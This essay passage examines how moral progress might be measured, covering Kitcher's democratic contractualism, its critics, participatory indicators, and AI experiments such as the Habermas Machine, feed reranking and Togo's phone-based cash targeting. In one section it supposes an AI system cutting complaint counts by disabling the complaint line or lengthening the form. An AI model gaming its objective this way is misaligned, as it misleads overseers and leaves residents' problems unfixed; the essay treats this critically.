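Kitcher proposes giving priority to the original function of remedying altruism failures. O'Connor and colleagues ask what justifies this, and find two answers in his book. The first is that his proposals fit together. They reply that coherence is easy to achieve, since many harsh and simplistic moral codes are coherent too. The second is that his proposals continue the ethical project people already have. In response, they distinguish practical necessity from value. A society may be unable to rebuild its morality from nothing, but that does not show that it ought to stay close to what it has.

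O'Connor and colleagues support this with Kitcher's own examples of progress, such as the end of slavery and the growth of women's rights. If historians found that abolition had made people's moral beliefs less coherent and had broken sharply with tradition, we would still call it progress. They conclude that we do so because abolition agrees with the values we hold most dear. They accept that, as a result, nobody can refute a defender of slavery by explaining what morality is for. We can call him cruel or unfair and stand up for our values, but we can't show that the history of ethics supports them.

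They also doubt that Kitcher has identified the original function. They think that early rules helped people coordinate in many ways that had little to do with altruism, and that "the promotion of social coordination" would describe the function better. The difference could matter a great deal to an indicator, because a caste system in which everyone knows who does which job might coordinate people very well while those at the top ignore the wishes of those at the bottom. Kitcher replies that coordination typically fails because people are not responding to one another. Even if he is right, a society could coordinate well without being responsive.

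Kitcher answers the main objection by saying that O'Connor and colleagues have asked the wrong question. He says people always begin with a mixture of factual beliefs and moral commitments, so they never have to derive a morality from bare facts. The real question is how a group should revise the mixture when it learns something new. He compares this to the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. Coherence then only has to help people choose between two ways of continuing the morality they have, not justify one from the ground up. Kitcher argues that continuing to give priority to the original function is more coherent than subordinating or abandoning it.

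Kitcher also draws a comparison with chemistry. Over about two decades, chemists gave up the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and adopted Lavoisier's new chemistry. They had good reasons for the change, though no formal proof, and those reasons included judgments about which problems were most urgent. He thinks people can similarly come to see today's global tensions as similar to those in early human bands, and reasonably decide that altruism failures are now a worldwide problem.

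The comparison fairly describes how people change their minds. But a chemist who clung to phlogiston found it increasingly hard to explain his own experiments, while a rich man who cares only about his own country may face no such difficulty. He can consider the analogy with early bands, but it will persuade him only if he already cares somewhat about people far away.

In his reply, Kitcher says that individuals, however well informed, can only propose how much weight each function should have, and that the actual weights depend on a collective decision. Experts can settle a question on their own only if they can improve one function without harming another. So Kitcher would agree that the researcher cannot find *w* in her data, which is the main point for someone who wants to measure progress. He disagrees with his critics about whether the history of ethics gives her community a reason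 to prefer one value to another.

### Verdicts that hold on every reasonable list

People who draw up different lists of problems may still agree about whether a particular change is an improvement. A researcher could confine herself to such cases by collecting all the reasonable lists and calling a change progress only if it is an improvement according to every list.

Suppose a government builds better grain stores, so that 100,000 fewer people go hungry, and nothing else changes. This passes the test, because every reasonable list counts hunger as a problem. Now suppose the government achieves the same result by admitting 20,000 farm workers from abroad. The reform still passes on a list that contains only hunger. It does even better on a list that includes closed borders as a problem. But a nationalist's list might treat the arrival of each immigrant as being as bad as *k* people going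 hungry, which gives a score of

*100,000 − 20,000k*

This is positive only if *k* is less than 5. The reform therefore passes if no reasonable list puts *k* at 5 or more, even if people disagree about whether it should be 0, 1 or 4. Sometimes people can judge a reform by setting a rough limit on their disagreement, without resolving it.

The method has a precedent in economics, where Amartya Sen defended partial rankings, which compare some situations and leave others unranked. It can also clarify what people disagree about. If the verdict on a reform changes only when *k* reaches 5, opponents have to argue that one immigrant is as bad as five hungry people, which few would want to do in public.

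The drawback is that most reforms change many things at once. Even the grain stores cost money, so someone who regards taxes as a serious problem may object to them. Adding another list can never increase the number of changes that pass, and usually reduces it. With enough lists, the test becomes much like the strict test Kitcher rejects, under which a change is progress only if no function suffers. It would then give no result for most of the changes people care about. A government might also treat the lack of a result as a reason to leave things as they are, which would favor those who benefit from the present arrangements.

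The researcher must also decide which lists are reasonable. If she includes the slaveholders' list, abolition fails the test, because it deprived them of what they considered their property. If she excludes it, she is making a moral judgment. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova describes the same difficulty in research on well-being. Psychologists variously treat well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as flourishing. They could report results for all three, but Alexandrova sees no reason to stop there, since other traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state. Nobody can study every conception, so researchers must judge which are plausible.

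Still, excluding some lists requires much less agreement than choosing one. A socialist and a libertarian who agree about almost nothing else can both refuse to count the loss of a slave as a harm to his owner. They can then use the test to find the improvements that their remaining lists have in common, which will usually include less hunger and fewer killings.

### Measures that admit their values

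Alexandrova herself proposes keeping value judgments in science and setting rules for them. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it is an empirical claim about causes or correlations and at least one of its terms is defined by a value judgment. For example, to show that long commutes go with lower well-being, researchers need both data and a view of what it is for a life to go well. "The reform reduced unmet need" is also a mixed claim, as the disputes over theories of need and over contraception illustrate.

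The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to separate factual findings from value judgments. Following his advice, a researcher would say only that *if* moral progress means less hunger and less violence, then the reform produced progress. She would leave others to decide whether that definition is right. This approach is attractive because readers who reject the definition can see at once that the result does not apply to them.

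Alexandrova objects that the value judgments have only moved. Somebody still has to choose which definitions are worth studying, and more value judgments come up as the work proceeds. A study of children's well-being, for instance, may have to distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. She also thinks that Nagel's division of labour wastes what researchers learn. Following Elizabeth Anderson, she gives the example of divorce. Researchers who think of divorce only as a loss will study people's shock and loneliness just afterwards. Those who know more about its consequences may also see it as a chance to grow, and will follow people for years to see how they cope. Their observations have improved their judgment about what to look for, so their factual knowledge and their values develop together.

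Her objection shows that a conditional statement does not remove values from research. Such statements may still be useful, and researchers can state their definition as an "if" while also explaining why they chose it.

Alexandrova is most concerned about two dangers. "Imposition" means using a conception of well-being that the people being studied have good reason to reject. She mentions a proposal by economists to measure a nation's well-being by its people's ratio of positive to negative emotions, although they may also care about kindness, trust or justice. "Inattention" means not noticing that one has made a value judgment. For example, a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

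Her rules are that researchers should make the values in their methods and measures explicit, check whether those values hold up across people's disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. The second rule is close to the test of agreement on every reasonable list. She also accepts a rule of impartiality, under which researchers' values should play no further part in whether they accept a result once they have made the value decisions behind their measures and methods. Researchers who follow this rule would publish their problem list before looking at the data, and would not add immigration to it after finding that a government they dislike had reduced hunger.

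She can be impartial in this way and still use a bad list. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who measure well-being by life satisfaction can never find that a constant complainer's life is going well, and those who measure it by pleasant emotions can never find that a tortured artist is doing well, however firmly the artist endorses her life. Similarly, greater honesty would not have corrected a conflict index for Jamaica.

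On this view, a measure is objective if its values have been through a public process that gives people reason to trust it. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, a summary of her position, Alexandrova says that the legitimacy of the science depends on making value judgments openly, including the relevant parties and paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on getting well-being "right". This is a reasonable standard for most official statistics. The dispute over unmet need for contraception might have caused less confusion if every report had stated that the figure includes women who do not want contraception.

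This is a weaker kind of objectivity than a thermometer has. Alexandrova claims only that the process gives reasons for trust to the community that carried it out, so people elsewhere, or later, may have no reason to accept the result. Exposing a value also doesn't refute it. If a Jamaican planter had published an index and noted that it left out the needs of enslaved people, many of his readers in London would have found nothing wrong with it. Consulting the enslaved people would have done far more than the note. But the planter would have denied that they were relevant parties, so the designers of the consultation would have had to overrule him before it began.

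## Can a fair procedure choose the problems?

A researcher could let a procedure produce the list of problems instead of drawing it up herself. People who dislike the list could still have a reason to accept it, much as voters accept an election result when their side loses. Kitcher proposes a conversation that would settle which conditions are problems, while Jaeggi proposes looking at whether a society changes by learning. A third approach, which researchers have actually tried, is to design the measure with the people whose lives it describes.

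### Kitcher's eleven principles

In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) says he wants moral progress to become "more systematic and secure, less chancy and less bloody". His method, democratic contractualism, has eleven principles, which Kellogg lists at the end of his review.

The procedure starts by treating a situation as provisionally problematic if any person or group resents that the accepted moral framework permits it, even if nobody else agrees. This improves on counting altruism failures, which would have required a researcher to side with Woolman against his contemporaries. Under Kitcher's later principle, she would only have to find out that the enslaved woman resented being sold.

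The principle concerns what morality permits, so it excludes most complaints in ordinary records. A tenant whose landlord illegally refuses to mend the heating resents a breach of rules that her neighbours already accept, so she needs a court rather than a change in morality. But if law and opinion both allow landlords to evict families in winter, a tenant who resents that is challenging the rules themselves. The two tenants might write very similar letters. To sort them, a program would need to know what the people around each tenant accept, information the letters seldom include.

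No society can examine every resentment, so Kitcher adds a test of urgency. A complaint is urgent if people disposed to sympathise with those complaining would judge it urgent in a fully inclusive and well-informed discussion. The society can then take up urgent complaints in almost any order. It chooses badly only if everyone in the discussion ranks some neglected complaint above one it has taken up.

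Suppose a group must address complaint A before complaint B only if every representative ranks A higher. In a large group, this rule hardly restricts the choice. If each representative independently has a 95 percent chance of ranking A higher, ten will all do so about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), but fifty will do so only about 8 percent (0.95^50). If even one disagrees, the group could spend years on B before addressing A without breaking the rule.

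Kitcher calls the inquiry an ideal conversation. It represents every stakeholder's perspective, and the participants rely only on claims consistent with the best available information. They are also "mutually engaged", meaning roughly that they try to enter into one another's feelings and hopes. A situation is truly problematic if the participants in such a conversation would conclude that it is. A solution is justified if they would endorse the change in a conversation that included the stakeholders in both the old and new situations. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an indefinite series of further justified solutions.

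The last two principles deal with complaints that nobody voices and complaints that others dismiss. Even when nobody complains, a society should periodically ask whether it is right to reserve some ways of life for some people, as when it treats medicine as a career for men. Kellogg notes that Kitcher wants philosophers to help make sure societies ask this. If anyone argues that complainants do not deserve a sympathetic hearing because some ideals are not for people like them, the group has to open a second inquiry into that assumption.

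In Kitcher's procedure, people decide which restrictions to review first by estimating how much suffering and confinement each would cause if its usual justification were wrong. Such an estimate could be useful, but Kitcher's version leaves out how likely the justification is to be wrong. Keeping ten-year-olds out of full-time work would rank high, because it would confine a very large number of people if they were in fact ready for it. A reviewer with limited time would also want to know which justifications are likely to be wrong, and people disagree about that for the same reasons that they disagree about the restrictions.

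### Virginia Minor's complaint

In 1872 a registrar in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter because she was a woman. Missouri did not let a married woman sue in her own name, so her husband sued with her. In 1875 nine male justices of the Supreme Court agreed that she was a citizen but ruled that citizenship did not give her the vote.

Minor's lawsuit easily meets the first condition. She resented a rule that most Americans accepted. A program searching court records would find her case but miss women who felt the same and had no husband willing to go to court.

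The representatives would then have to rank the complaint against others from the same years, when the Ku Klux Klan was attacking Black voters in the South and children worked long shifts in textile mills. A program could instantly check whether all the representatives had ranked one complaint above another, but it could not produce the rankings, because they depend on how the representatives respond to people they have been asked to sympathise with.

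The next step is the conversation, in which women would not all have agreed about suffrage. A group of prominent women had petitioned Congress against it in 1871. Opponents also argued that women were too delicate for politics. The participants could have tested that claim against experience in the Wyoming Territory, where women had been voting since 1870, and a program could have found the evidence for them. The program would have had more trouble telling whether the men listening to Minor were trying to understand her.

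| Step | What a program could compute | What people would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody resents what morality permits | How many petitions and lawsuits object to the rule | Whether the objection is to the rule or to a breach of it |
| The complaint is urgent | Whether every representative ranks it above another complaint | The rankings |
| An ideal conversation finds a real problem | Whether claims fit the evidence, and who has spoken | Who the stakeholders are, and whether the participants are listening |
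| The stakeholders endorse a solution | How many of them endorse it | Whether they do so freely, and how many is enough |
| The change would last | How long the rule has survived | Whether people kept it for good reasons |
| Society reviews its restrictions | Which groups are rare in which occupations | Whether those who stay away are content or resigned |

The fifth step is probably the most misleading, though it looks the easiest to compute. American women have had a constitutional right to vote for more than a century, since 1920, but Missouri had kept women from voting for nearly a century before that. How long a rule lasts is weak evidence of whether it would survive Kitcher's conversations, because nobody was holding those conversations while these rules were in force.

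The principles are hard to use as a measure mainly because, like Fuerstein's deep satisfaction, they concern what people *would* conclude under conditions that no society has met. AI mediators may make it cheaper to hold assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, but an assembly is good evidence only if it comes close to those conditions. To judge whether it does, a researcher has to know who ought to be included.

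### Who takes part?

Abortion is a hard case for Kitcher's procedure. Many opponents regard the foetus as the stakeholder with the most to lose, and would want someone to speak for it. Many defenders of abortion rights deny that an early foetus has any perspective to represent. The two sides therefore disagree about who should be represented in the conversation, and the conversation cannot settle that before it starts. Kellogg observes that the debate over assisted dying has become comparatively stable while abortion remains bitterly contested. One reason may be that both sides in the assisted-dying debate agree about who the patient is.

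The history of ethics does not settle who should take part in the procedure either. Kitcher models the early ethical project on the !Kung, whose adults work out their rules together on fairly equal terms. Thomas (2014), in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors*, replies that many Native American societies around the time of first contact with Europeans were highly stratified and excluded whole classes of adults from such discussions. He thinks early human societies probably varied too. Kitcher can still claim that rules remedied altruism failures, since, as Thomas points out, unequal rules can also limit them. But if only some early groups made their rules together, then Kitcher is recommending that everybody be included, and he needs a moral reason for it.

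Rules about how participants should behave raise a further difficulty. *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded* (Lalumera, 2025) questions the role of expertise in the conversation and finds a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. A woman who has escaped from slavery might well refuse to enter sympathetically into the feelings of the man who sold her children. If taking part requires such sympathy from everyone, the organisers would have to exclude the person whose testimony matters most. They could excuse her and still require it of him, which seems right to most people now, but they would then have decided who wronged whom before anyone had spoken.

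Thomas also objects that Kitcher's method relies too much on thinking and talking. On Dewey's view, much of what people do is habit, and habits depend on surroundings, so reformers may have to change the surroundings first. For example, a town council could give fathers paid leave and see how they do at looking after babies, rather than debate for years whether they are suited to it. The trial would produce better evidence, but the fathers would bear the consequences while it ran, and somebody would have to decide to start it.

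### Resentment at losing a privilege

Kitcher's first principle applies to privileged people too. A man who resented having to share the vote with women in 1920 made the new situation provisionally problematic, just as Minor had made the old one. The people judging the urgency of his complaint would have had to start out sympathetic to him. He would also have had a place in the conversation about whether to give women the vote, because justified solutions require the perspectives of stakeholders in both situations.

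It is reasonable for a procedure to hear people who lose a privilege, because they may also have a good complaint. When a city opens the taxi trade to everyone, drivers who hold expensive licences lose an unfair advantage, but some of them borrowed heavily to buy those licences and now can't repay the loans.

Equal treatment at the start does not guarantee equal success at the end. Kitcher can expect that a man who really understood what exclusion meant to Minor would drop his objection, and many men would have. But whether the whole group would do so depends on how the participants combine the feelings they have come to share. Thomas explains that Kitcher takes his idea of mutual engagement from Adam Smith, who thought that people mirror one another's experiences. People can mirror someone's loss without knowing how much it should count against another person's gain.

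Suppose a reform causes each of 900 privileged people 1 unit of distress and spares each of 80 others 10 units. Equally sympathetic participants can disagree about whether to accept it. Those who add up the distress will reject the reform, because it causes 900 units and prevents 800, while those who compare the strongest individual complaint on each side will accept it, because 10 is more than 1.

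Kitcher also thinks people should set aside "contaminated" desires. If 500 of the 900 units of loss come from no longer being able to look down on the other group, and the participants disregard them, the loss falls to 400 and the reform passes on either method. But somebody has to decide that the wish to look down on people does not count. A language model that rated the strength of resentment in letters from both sides would not help with that decision, because people can feel contempt as strongly as humiliation.

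Fuerstein describes two ways a traditionalist can resist the demands of an aggrieved group. He can say that its concerns don't matter, which few people now say openly, or he can grant that they matter but deny that its members know what they need. Kitcher's final principle works well against the second response, because it requires an inquiry into whether these people are unfit to judge. But if the inquirers must treat their judgment as equal to anyone else's from the start, the traditionalist will say that they have assumed what he denies. I think they should treat it as equal, and most liberals will agree, but he is right that the procedure presupposes this equality.

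### Learning and unlearning

Jaeggi counts a change as progressive if it is part of a cumulative process by which a society learns to deal with its second-order problems, and as regressive if something has blocked that process. She does not try to bring everyone into a conversation.

Jaeggi does not claim that her standard is neutral, though it might seem to avoid choosing values. She calls progress a "thick" concept, like cruelty or exploitation, which both describes and evaluates. Like Kitcher, she starts with progress, and thinks that people find out what is good by understanding which changes are progressive.

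On her account, people perceive something as a problem partly because it disappoints expectations that their own social order has created, so she also does not think a researcher has to bring a list of problems from outside. Minor's case fits this account well, because the republic claimed to govern by the consent of the governed but did not allow her, a citizen, to give or withhold hers. The approach is less helpful with a society that openly promises some of its members nothing.

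Fuerstein objects that nobody can distinguish learning from unlearning without a prior standard. We say that a student has learned biology when her beliefs come to match what the best evidence supports. He thinks the growth of women's rights also looks like learning because we already believe women are entitled to those rights. Jaeggi describes learning as an expanded understanding that overcomes self-deception. Fuerstein answers that falsehoods can also expand a person's view of the world. Someone who takes up a conspiracy theory, for example, may see how banks, newspapers and vaccines fit together. To call that self-deception, we have to know that the theory is false.

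As with immigration, agreeing on the facts may not be enough. Fuerstein points out that someone could accept that gender roles are not natural and still think people live better with traditional ones.

In *Trust the Process*, Sauer argues that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral progress. Sauer's example of learning without progress is the Wannsee Conference, where officials who met in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews were using experience to solve what they considered a problem. Progress can also happen without learning, as when banning thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, or opening marriage to gay couples made things better without improving anyone's ability to solve problems. In the case of marriage, Sauer says, people who had been shut out for no good reason gained access to an existing solution.

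Jaeggi has a partial answer to the first example. She denies that solving a problem means making a practice work again, because regressive solutions could then count as successful. In her view, a successful solution has to change how a society learns and open it to new experience, and the Nazis closed themselves to the experience of the people they were killing. This is true and important, but every institution ignores somebody's experience, and we regard the Nazis' omission as decisive because we think the victims mattered as much as anyone.

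Thalidomide is a poor example for Sauer. After the disaster, several countries rewrote their laws on testing drugs, and a 1962 law in the United States required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Those reforms are close to what Jaeggi means by learning to learn. She could say that withdrawing the drug was an improvement and that the new laws were progress. Gay marriage is a harder case for her, although one could argue that couples and courts learned something about what marriage is for.

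Sauer also doubts that a standard of learning makes judgments of progress less condescending, though this is part of the case for it. The standard still implies that a society that has gone through a learning process has progressed further than one that has not. He thinks there is nothing wrong with saying so, as long as nobody treats it as permission to invade. Adults can say that they read better than seven-year-olds without disrespecting the children or using force against them. The comparison is a little too convenient, since children generally grow up to read as well as their teachers and do not usually dispute what they are taught.

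Fuerstein puts the same point as a dilemma. If Jaeggi's theory can show that restricting women's lives is regressive in Germany, it should be able to show the same for Nigeria or Pakistan, and it will then produce the rankings of societies she hopes to avoid. If it cannot show this for Nigeria, it is unlikely to give clear verdicts about Germany. Wiersma (2026), in *Progress, Objectivism, and Philosophy of History*, is more sympathetic and thinks Jaeggi can escape the philosopher Amy Allen's critique of progress, because a formal theory need not claim that one form of life is superior to another.

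Wiersma's own objection is that Jaeggi must explain what makes a procedure for solving second-order problems successful. He argues that she must accept either a form of objectivism or a progressive reading of history. Objectivism would mean that some ways of learning are better regardless of what anyone's history has taught them, so she would be relying on the independent standard she wanted to do without. A progressive reading would let her trust present standards because earlier learning produced them, but only if she assumes that the earlier changes were progress.

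Analyse & Kritik published Jaeggi's summary in 2025 with seven commentaries. The issue's *Frontmatter* (2025) lists no reply from her, and the following issue of Analyse & Kritik (2026) contains none. Her best defence is probably that thick concepts can't be separated into a neutral description and a value, so asking for the standard behind "learning" is like asking for the standard behind "cruel". People use words like "cruel" competently without a theory, but they disagree about whether particular acts are cruel, and a measure has to produce a result in those cases.

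Suppose a researcher tries to measure learning by the share of official recommendations that a government carries out after an inquiry. A hospital service that investigates every avoidable death and changes its practice will score highly, and so will a border force that studies every boat that got through and closes the gap. Both have learned, and both may have learned to learn. To call either progressive, the researcher has to judge what it is learning to do.

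Evidence of blocked learning is more useful. A government that bans doctors from publishing figures on famine deaths, or fires statisticians who report bad news, is obstructing learning on almost any view of what it ought to learn. A researcher could count such acts and treat them as a warning that any of the government's other figures may be unreliable. The count would be less useful for judging whether an open society is using its knowledge well.

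### Measures designed with the people they describe

In *Democratising Measurement* (2022), Alexandrova and Mark Fabian, a public policy researcher, extend her rule about consulting the relevant parties. They argue that when a measure of well-being will guide public policy, scientists should share the value judgments behind it with everyone who has a stake in it.

Turn2us is a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. Its staff worked with academics and people who had been short of money themselves to define what it would mean for someone in that position to thrive. The people the charity served therefore helped define the concept it would use to judge its work. This process took place in practice, though it was a long way from Kitcher's ideal conversation.

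A larger project shows more clearly how joint design can change a list. ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement, worked with researchers at Oxford and teams in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, Britain and the United States. They published the results in 2019 as *The Hidden Dimensions of Poverty*. Of the 1,091 participants, 665 had lived in poverty, 262 worked with poor people and 164 were academics. To keep the professionals from dominating, the three groups first met separately to say what poverty consists of, then compared their answers.

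They agreed on nine dimensions. Three were unsurprising: too little income, a lack of decent work, and material and social deprivation. The rest included maltreatment by institutions, maltreatment by other people, and society's failure to recognise what people in poverty contribute. None of these last three is among the ten indicators of the Multidimensional Poverty Index. A mother who gets food for her children only after an official has humiliated her may have no unmet need on that index, but she is still deprived according to the jointly designed list. Kitcher would also be interested in the resentment of someone in her position.

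Joint design has changed measures of conflict too. Roger Mac Ginty and Pamina Firchow, who study peacebuilding, asked communities in South Africa, South Sudan, Uganda and Zimbabwe how they could tell whether their area was becoming more or less peaceful. Focus groups suggested signs, other community members helped choose among them, and the researchers used the chosen signs in surveys. One was whether dogs barked at night, since barking can mean that strangers are about. Another was whether people felt safe going outside to the toilet after dark, and UCDP and ACLED would not record either sign.

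These indicators are harder to compare. If one village tracks its dogs and the next tracks its market, a researcher cannot rank the two. Mac Ginty and Firchow group the signs into broader categories to get round this, but each step towards a common scale takes the measure further from what people said. The difficulty of comparing villages matters a great deal for a global index, but hardly at all for a village that wants to know whether it is better off than last year.

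The organisers still have to choose the participants. ATD Fourth World wanted to know what poverty is like, and the people who have lived in it know most about that, so it was sensible not to reserve a third of the seats for taxpayers who resent paying benefits. A list of *moral* problems has no such obvious group of experts, since the taxpayer has as much stake in the tax system as the claimant. The organisers can invite both, but they then have to decide how to combine the two sets of complaints, just as Kitcher's participants had to.

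Participants may also want to revise the list as they learn, which is a good reason to ask them again but makes trends harder to study. Suppose a community chooses five conditions for a decent life and meets three of them, scoring 60 percent. Five years later it meets four of the five, but people have added three conditions that it does not yet meet. Its score has risen to 80 percent on the old list but fallen to 50 percent, or 4 out of 8, on the new one. The researcher should publish both figures, because the old list shows that the community has dealt with one of its original problems and the new list shows that its members now expect more.

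## What happens when AI systems are set to reduce conflict or unmet need?

An official who reads a monthly count of complaints can disregard a low figure if she knows the complaints line was down for a week. An AI system instructed to minimize the count might learn to take the line down. An indicator that is good enough for monitoring a society may therefore be too weak for comparing policies, and dangerous as an AI system's goal.

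### Watching, comparing and aiming

Watching the count has the fewest requirements. The official needs a reporting rate that is steady or that she can estimate, and figures that arrive soon enough to be useful. If the count jumps, she can send someone to investigate before acting on it.

Comparing policies is harder because a policy can change the measure without changing the problem. An app that makes reporting easier, for example, can increase the number of reports even if the problem is no worse. The official therefore has to estimate the reporting rate under each policy. She also needs to compare the results with similar places that don't have the policy, to see what would have happened anyway. The measure has to include any harm the policy does elsewhere. If a city moves homeless people out of its centre, a count taken there will fall even though those people are still homeless.

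An indicator used as a system's aim has to stay accurate while the system searches for ways to change it. Suppose a district has 1,000 broken street lights and residents report half of them, making 500 complaints. A repair crew could fix 200 of the lights, which would reduce complaints to 400. Adding twenty questions to the complaint form would fix no lights, but if it cut the reporting rate to 25 percent, complaints would fall to 250. A system whose only aim was to minimise complaints would choose the longer form. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law.

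A long search also turns up flukes. Suppose a system tries 100 useless policies, and complaints vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percent in each trial. The luckiest policy will appear to cut complaints by about 12.5 percent. A second trial would expose the fluke but not the longer form, which lowers complaints every time. To catch that, the official needs a measure that the system is not trying to improve, such as an inspector's count of broken lights. The official also needs the authority to overrule the system.

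Experiments with AI systems have had narrower aims than reducing conflict or unmet need across a society, but three had aims close enough to show what can go right and wrong.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI mediator, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups of about five people in Britain discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked them and criticised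 the winner in writing, and the system used their criticisms to draft a revised set.

In all, 5,734 people took part. In 75 groups, participants compared the machine's statement with one by a group member who had been trained as a mediator and promised a bonus for winning. They preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. This advantage is modest, but the machine took seconds to write a statement and the human mediators took minutes. People also preferred the revised statements to the first ones in 64 to 68 percent of choices.

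The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side. Agreement rose after mediated discussion but not after people only read one another's opinions. The machine chose statements it predicted people would prefer, not statements that would score well on this measure, so the rise did not come from exploiting a flaw in the measure.

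The measure still has a flaw, because it can rise when a minority gives in and fall when the minority persuades others. Suppose five people are discussing whether landlords may evict families in winter, with four landlords in favour and one tenant against. Agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. If the tenant gives in, it rises to 100. If she persuades two of the landlords, it falls to 60 − 40 = 20. This could matter in practice, because support for the majority's position did grow during the experiments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight, but a minority can be well represented in a statement and still lose the argument.

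The experiments therefore reduced division, which is at most a sign of a moral problem. Nobody's rent or right to vote depended on the outcome. The researchers also chose the topics, using a language model to suggest questions and removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. Removing such questions is sensible in an experiment with volunteers, but a society that did the same would not discuss some of its worst problems. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them, largely because the subject was so divisive.

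Critics have also questioned consensus as an aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two objections. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's target and its way of combining opinions already contain a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, partly agree. They explain that an earlier version could count everyone's preferences equally or consider only the most dissatisfied member, and that the present design could amplify minorities. Someone has to choose among these options, much as Kitcher's participants had to choose between adding up everyone's distress and comparing the strongest complaints.

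An AI system can also help people treat each other better while they still disagree. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither changed position on policy. A measure of policy disagreement would have missed this improvement, even though refusing to hear opponents is closer to an altruism failure than disagreeing with them is.

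People still have to read and write for a mediator like the Habermas Machine. To save them time, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. But if two representatives reach agreement, the people they represent may dislike each other as much as before. A researcher would have to go back to those people to find out whether anything had changed.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

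In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether people feel warmer towards their political opponents when they see less hostility. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts on X. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

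The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of the 2024 presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed the study. After three days of ordinary use, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added more of them. The participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

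Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare the size of these changes to about three years of rising partisan animosity in the United States. People also reported less anger and sadness while using the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their use of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

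Random assignment makes this good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. The effect is small, though, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the effect may have faded later or might have grown with longer use. Whether the extension reduced a moral problem depends partly on how people act on their feelings. Contempt makes it easier to ignore someone's needs, so reducing it could prevent altruism failures, but nobody measured whether participants treated their opponents differently.

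Piccardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could build this kind of ranking into their feeds. Increasing warmth would then become something like a permanent aim, but the classifier does not consider whether hostility is deserved. In 1854 the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison publicly burned a copy of the US Constitution because it protected slavery. He despised the slaveholders' politicians, distrusted the institutions they ran and rejected compromise with them. A post in the same spirit might well have four of the eight features. Pushing it down the feed would probably make readers feel warmer towards slaveholders but would not help the slaves. A platform that adopted the ranking would need to check separately whose complaints it was pushing down.

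### Cash for poor people in Togo

During the pandemic, the government of Togo, a West African country of 8 million people, began sending emergency cash to residents' phones through a programme called Novissi, starting around the capital, Lomé. It then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside but had no complete register of households. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how the government extended the programme to 100 of the poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, or small districts. Poverty maps made with satellite images helped identify these cantons. Within them, a model used past phone records to estimate how much each applicant consumed.

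The charity GiveDirectly ran this stage with the government, paying hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021 (Aiken et al., 2021, *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo*). Applicants answered a short survey by text, and those who qualified received monthly payments for five months.

A model using phone records identified poor people better than geography alone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports an accuracy of 0.70 for the model, compared with 0.64 for choosing people by prefecture and 0.59 for choosing them by canton. These scores are the chance that a method ranks a random poor person as poorer than a random better-off one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The model also wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods did. If a geographic method missed 500 people, the model would miss between 395 and 480.

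The model misjudged many of the people the programme missed, and its accuracy varied between regions. It never assessed others, because nobody could register without a SIM card and poor people outside the 100 cantons did not qualify for this stage. Sharing a phone could also cause errors, because the records then describe several people at once. A widow who borrows her nephew's phone may look as well off as he is. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, a 2022 study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, found phone records nearly as accurate as data on possessions or consumption, but only among very poor households that owned a phone. That comparison leaves out households without phones, which the method would be certain to miss.

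Of the three systems, Togo's is the most likely to have reduced a moral problem, since cash buys food regardless of what anyone thinks of the government. But its accuracy figures show who received the money, not how it affected them. To find out how much hunger the money prevented, a researcher would have to compare recipients with similar families who received nothing.

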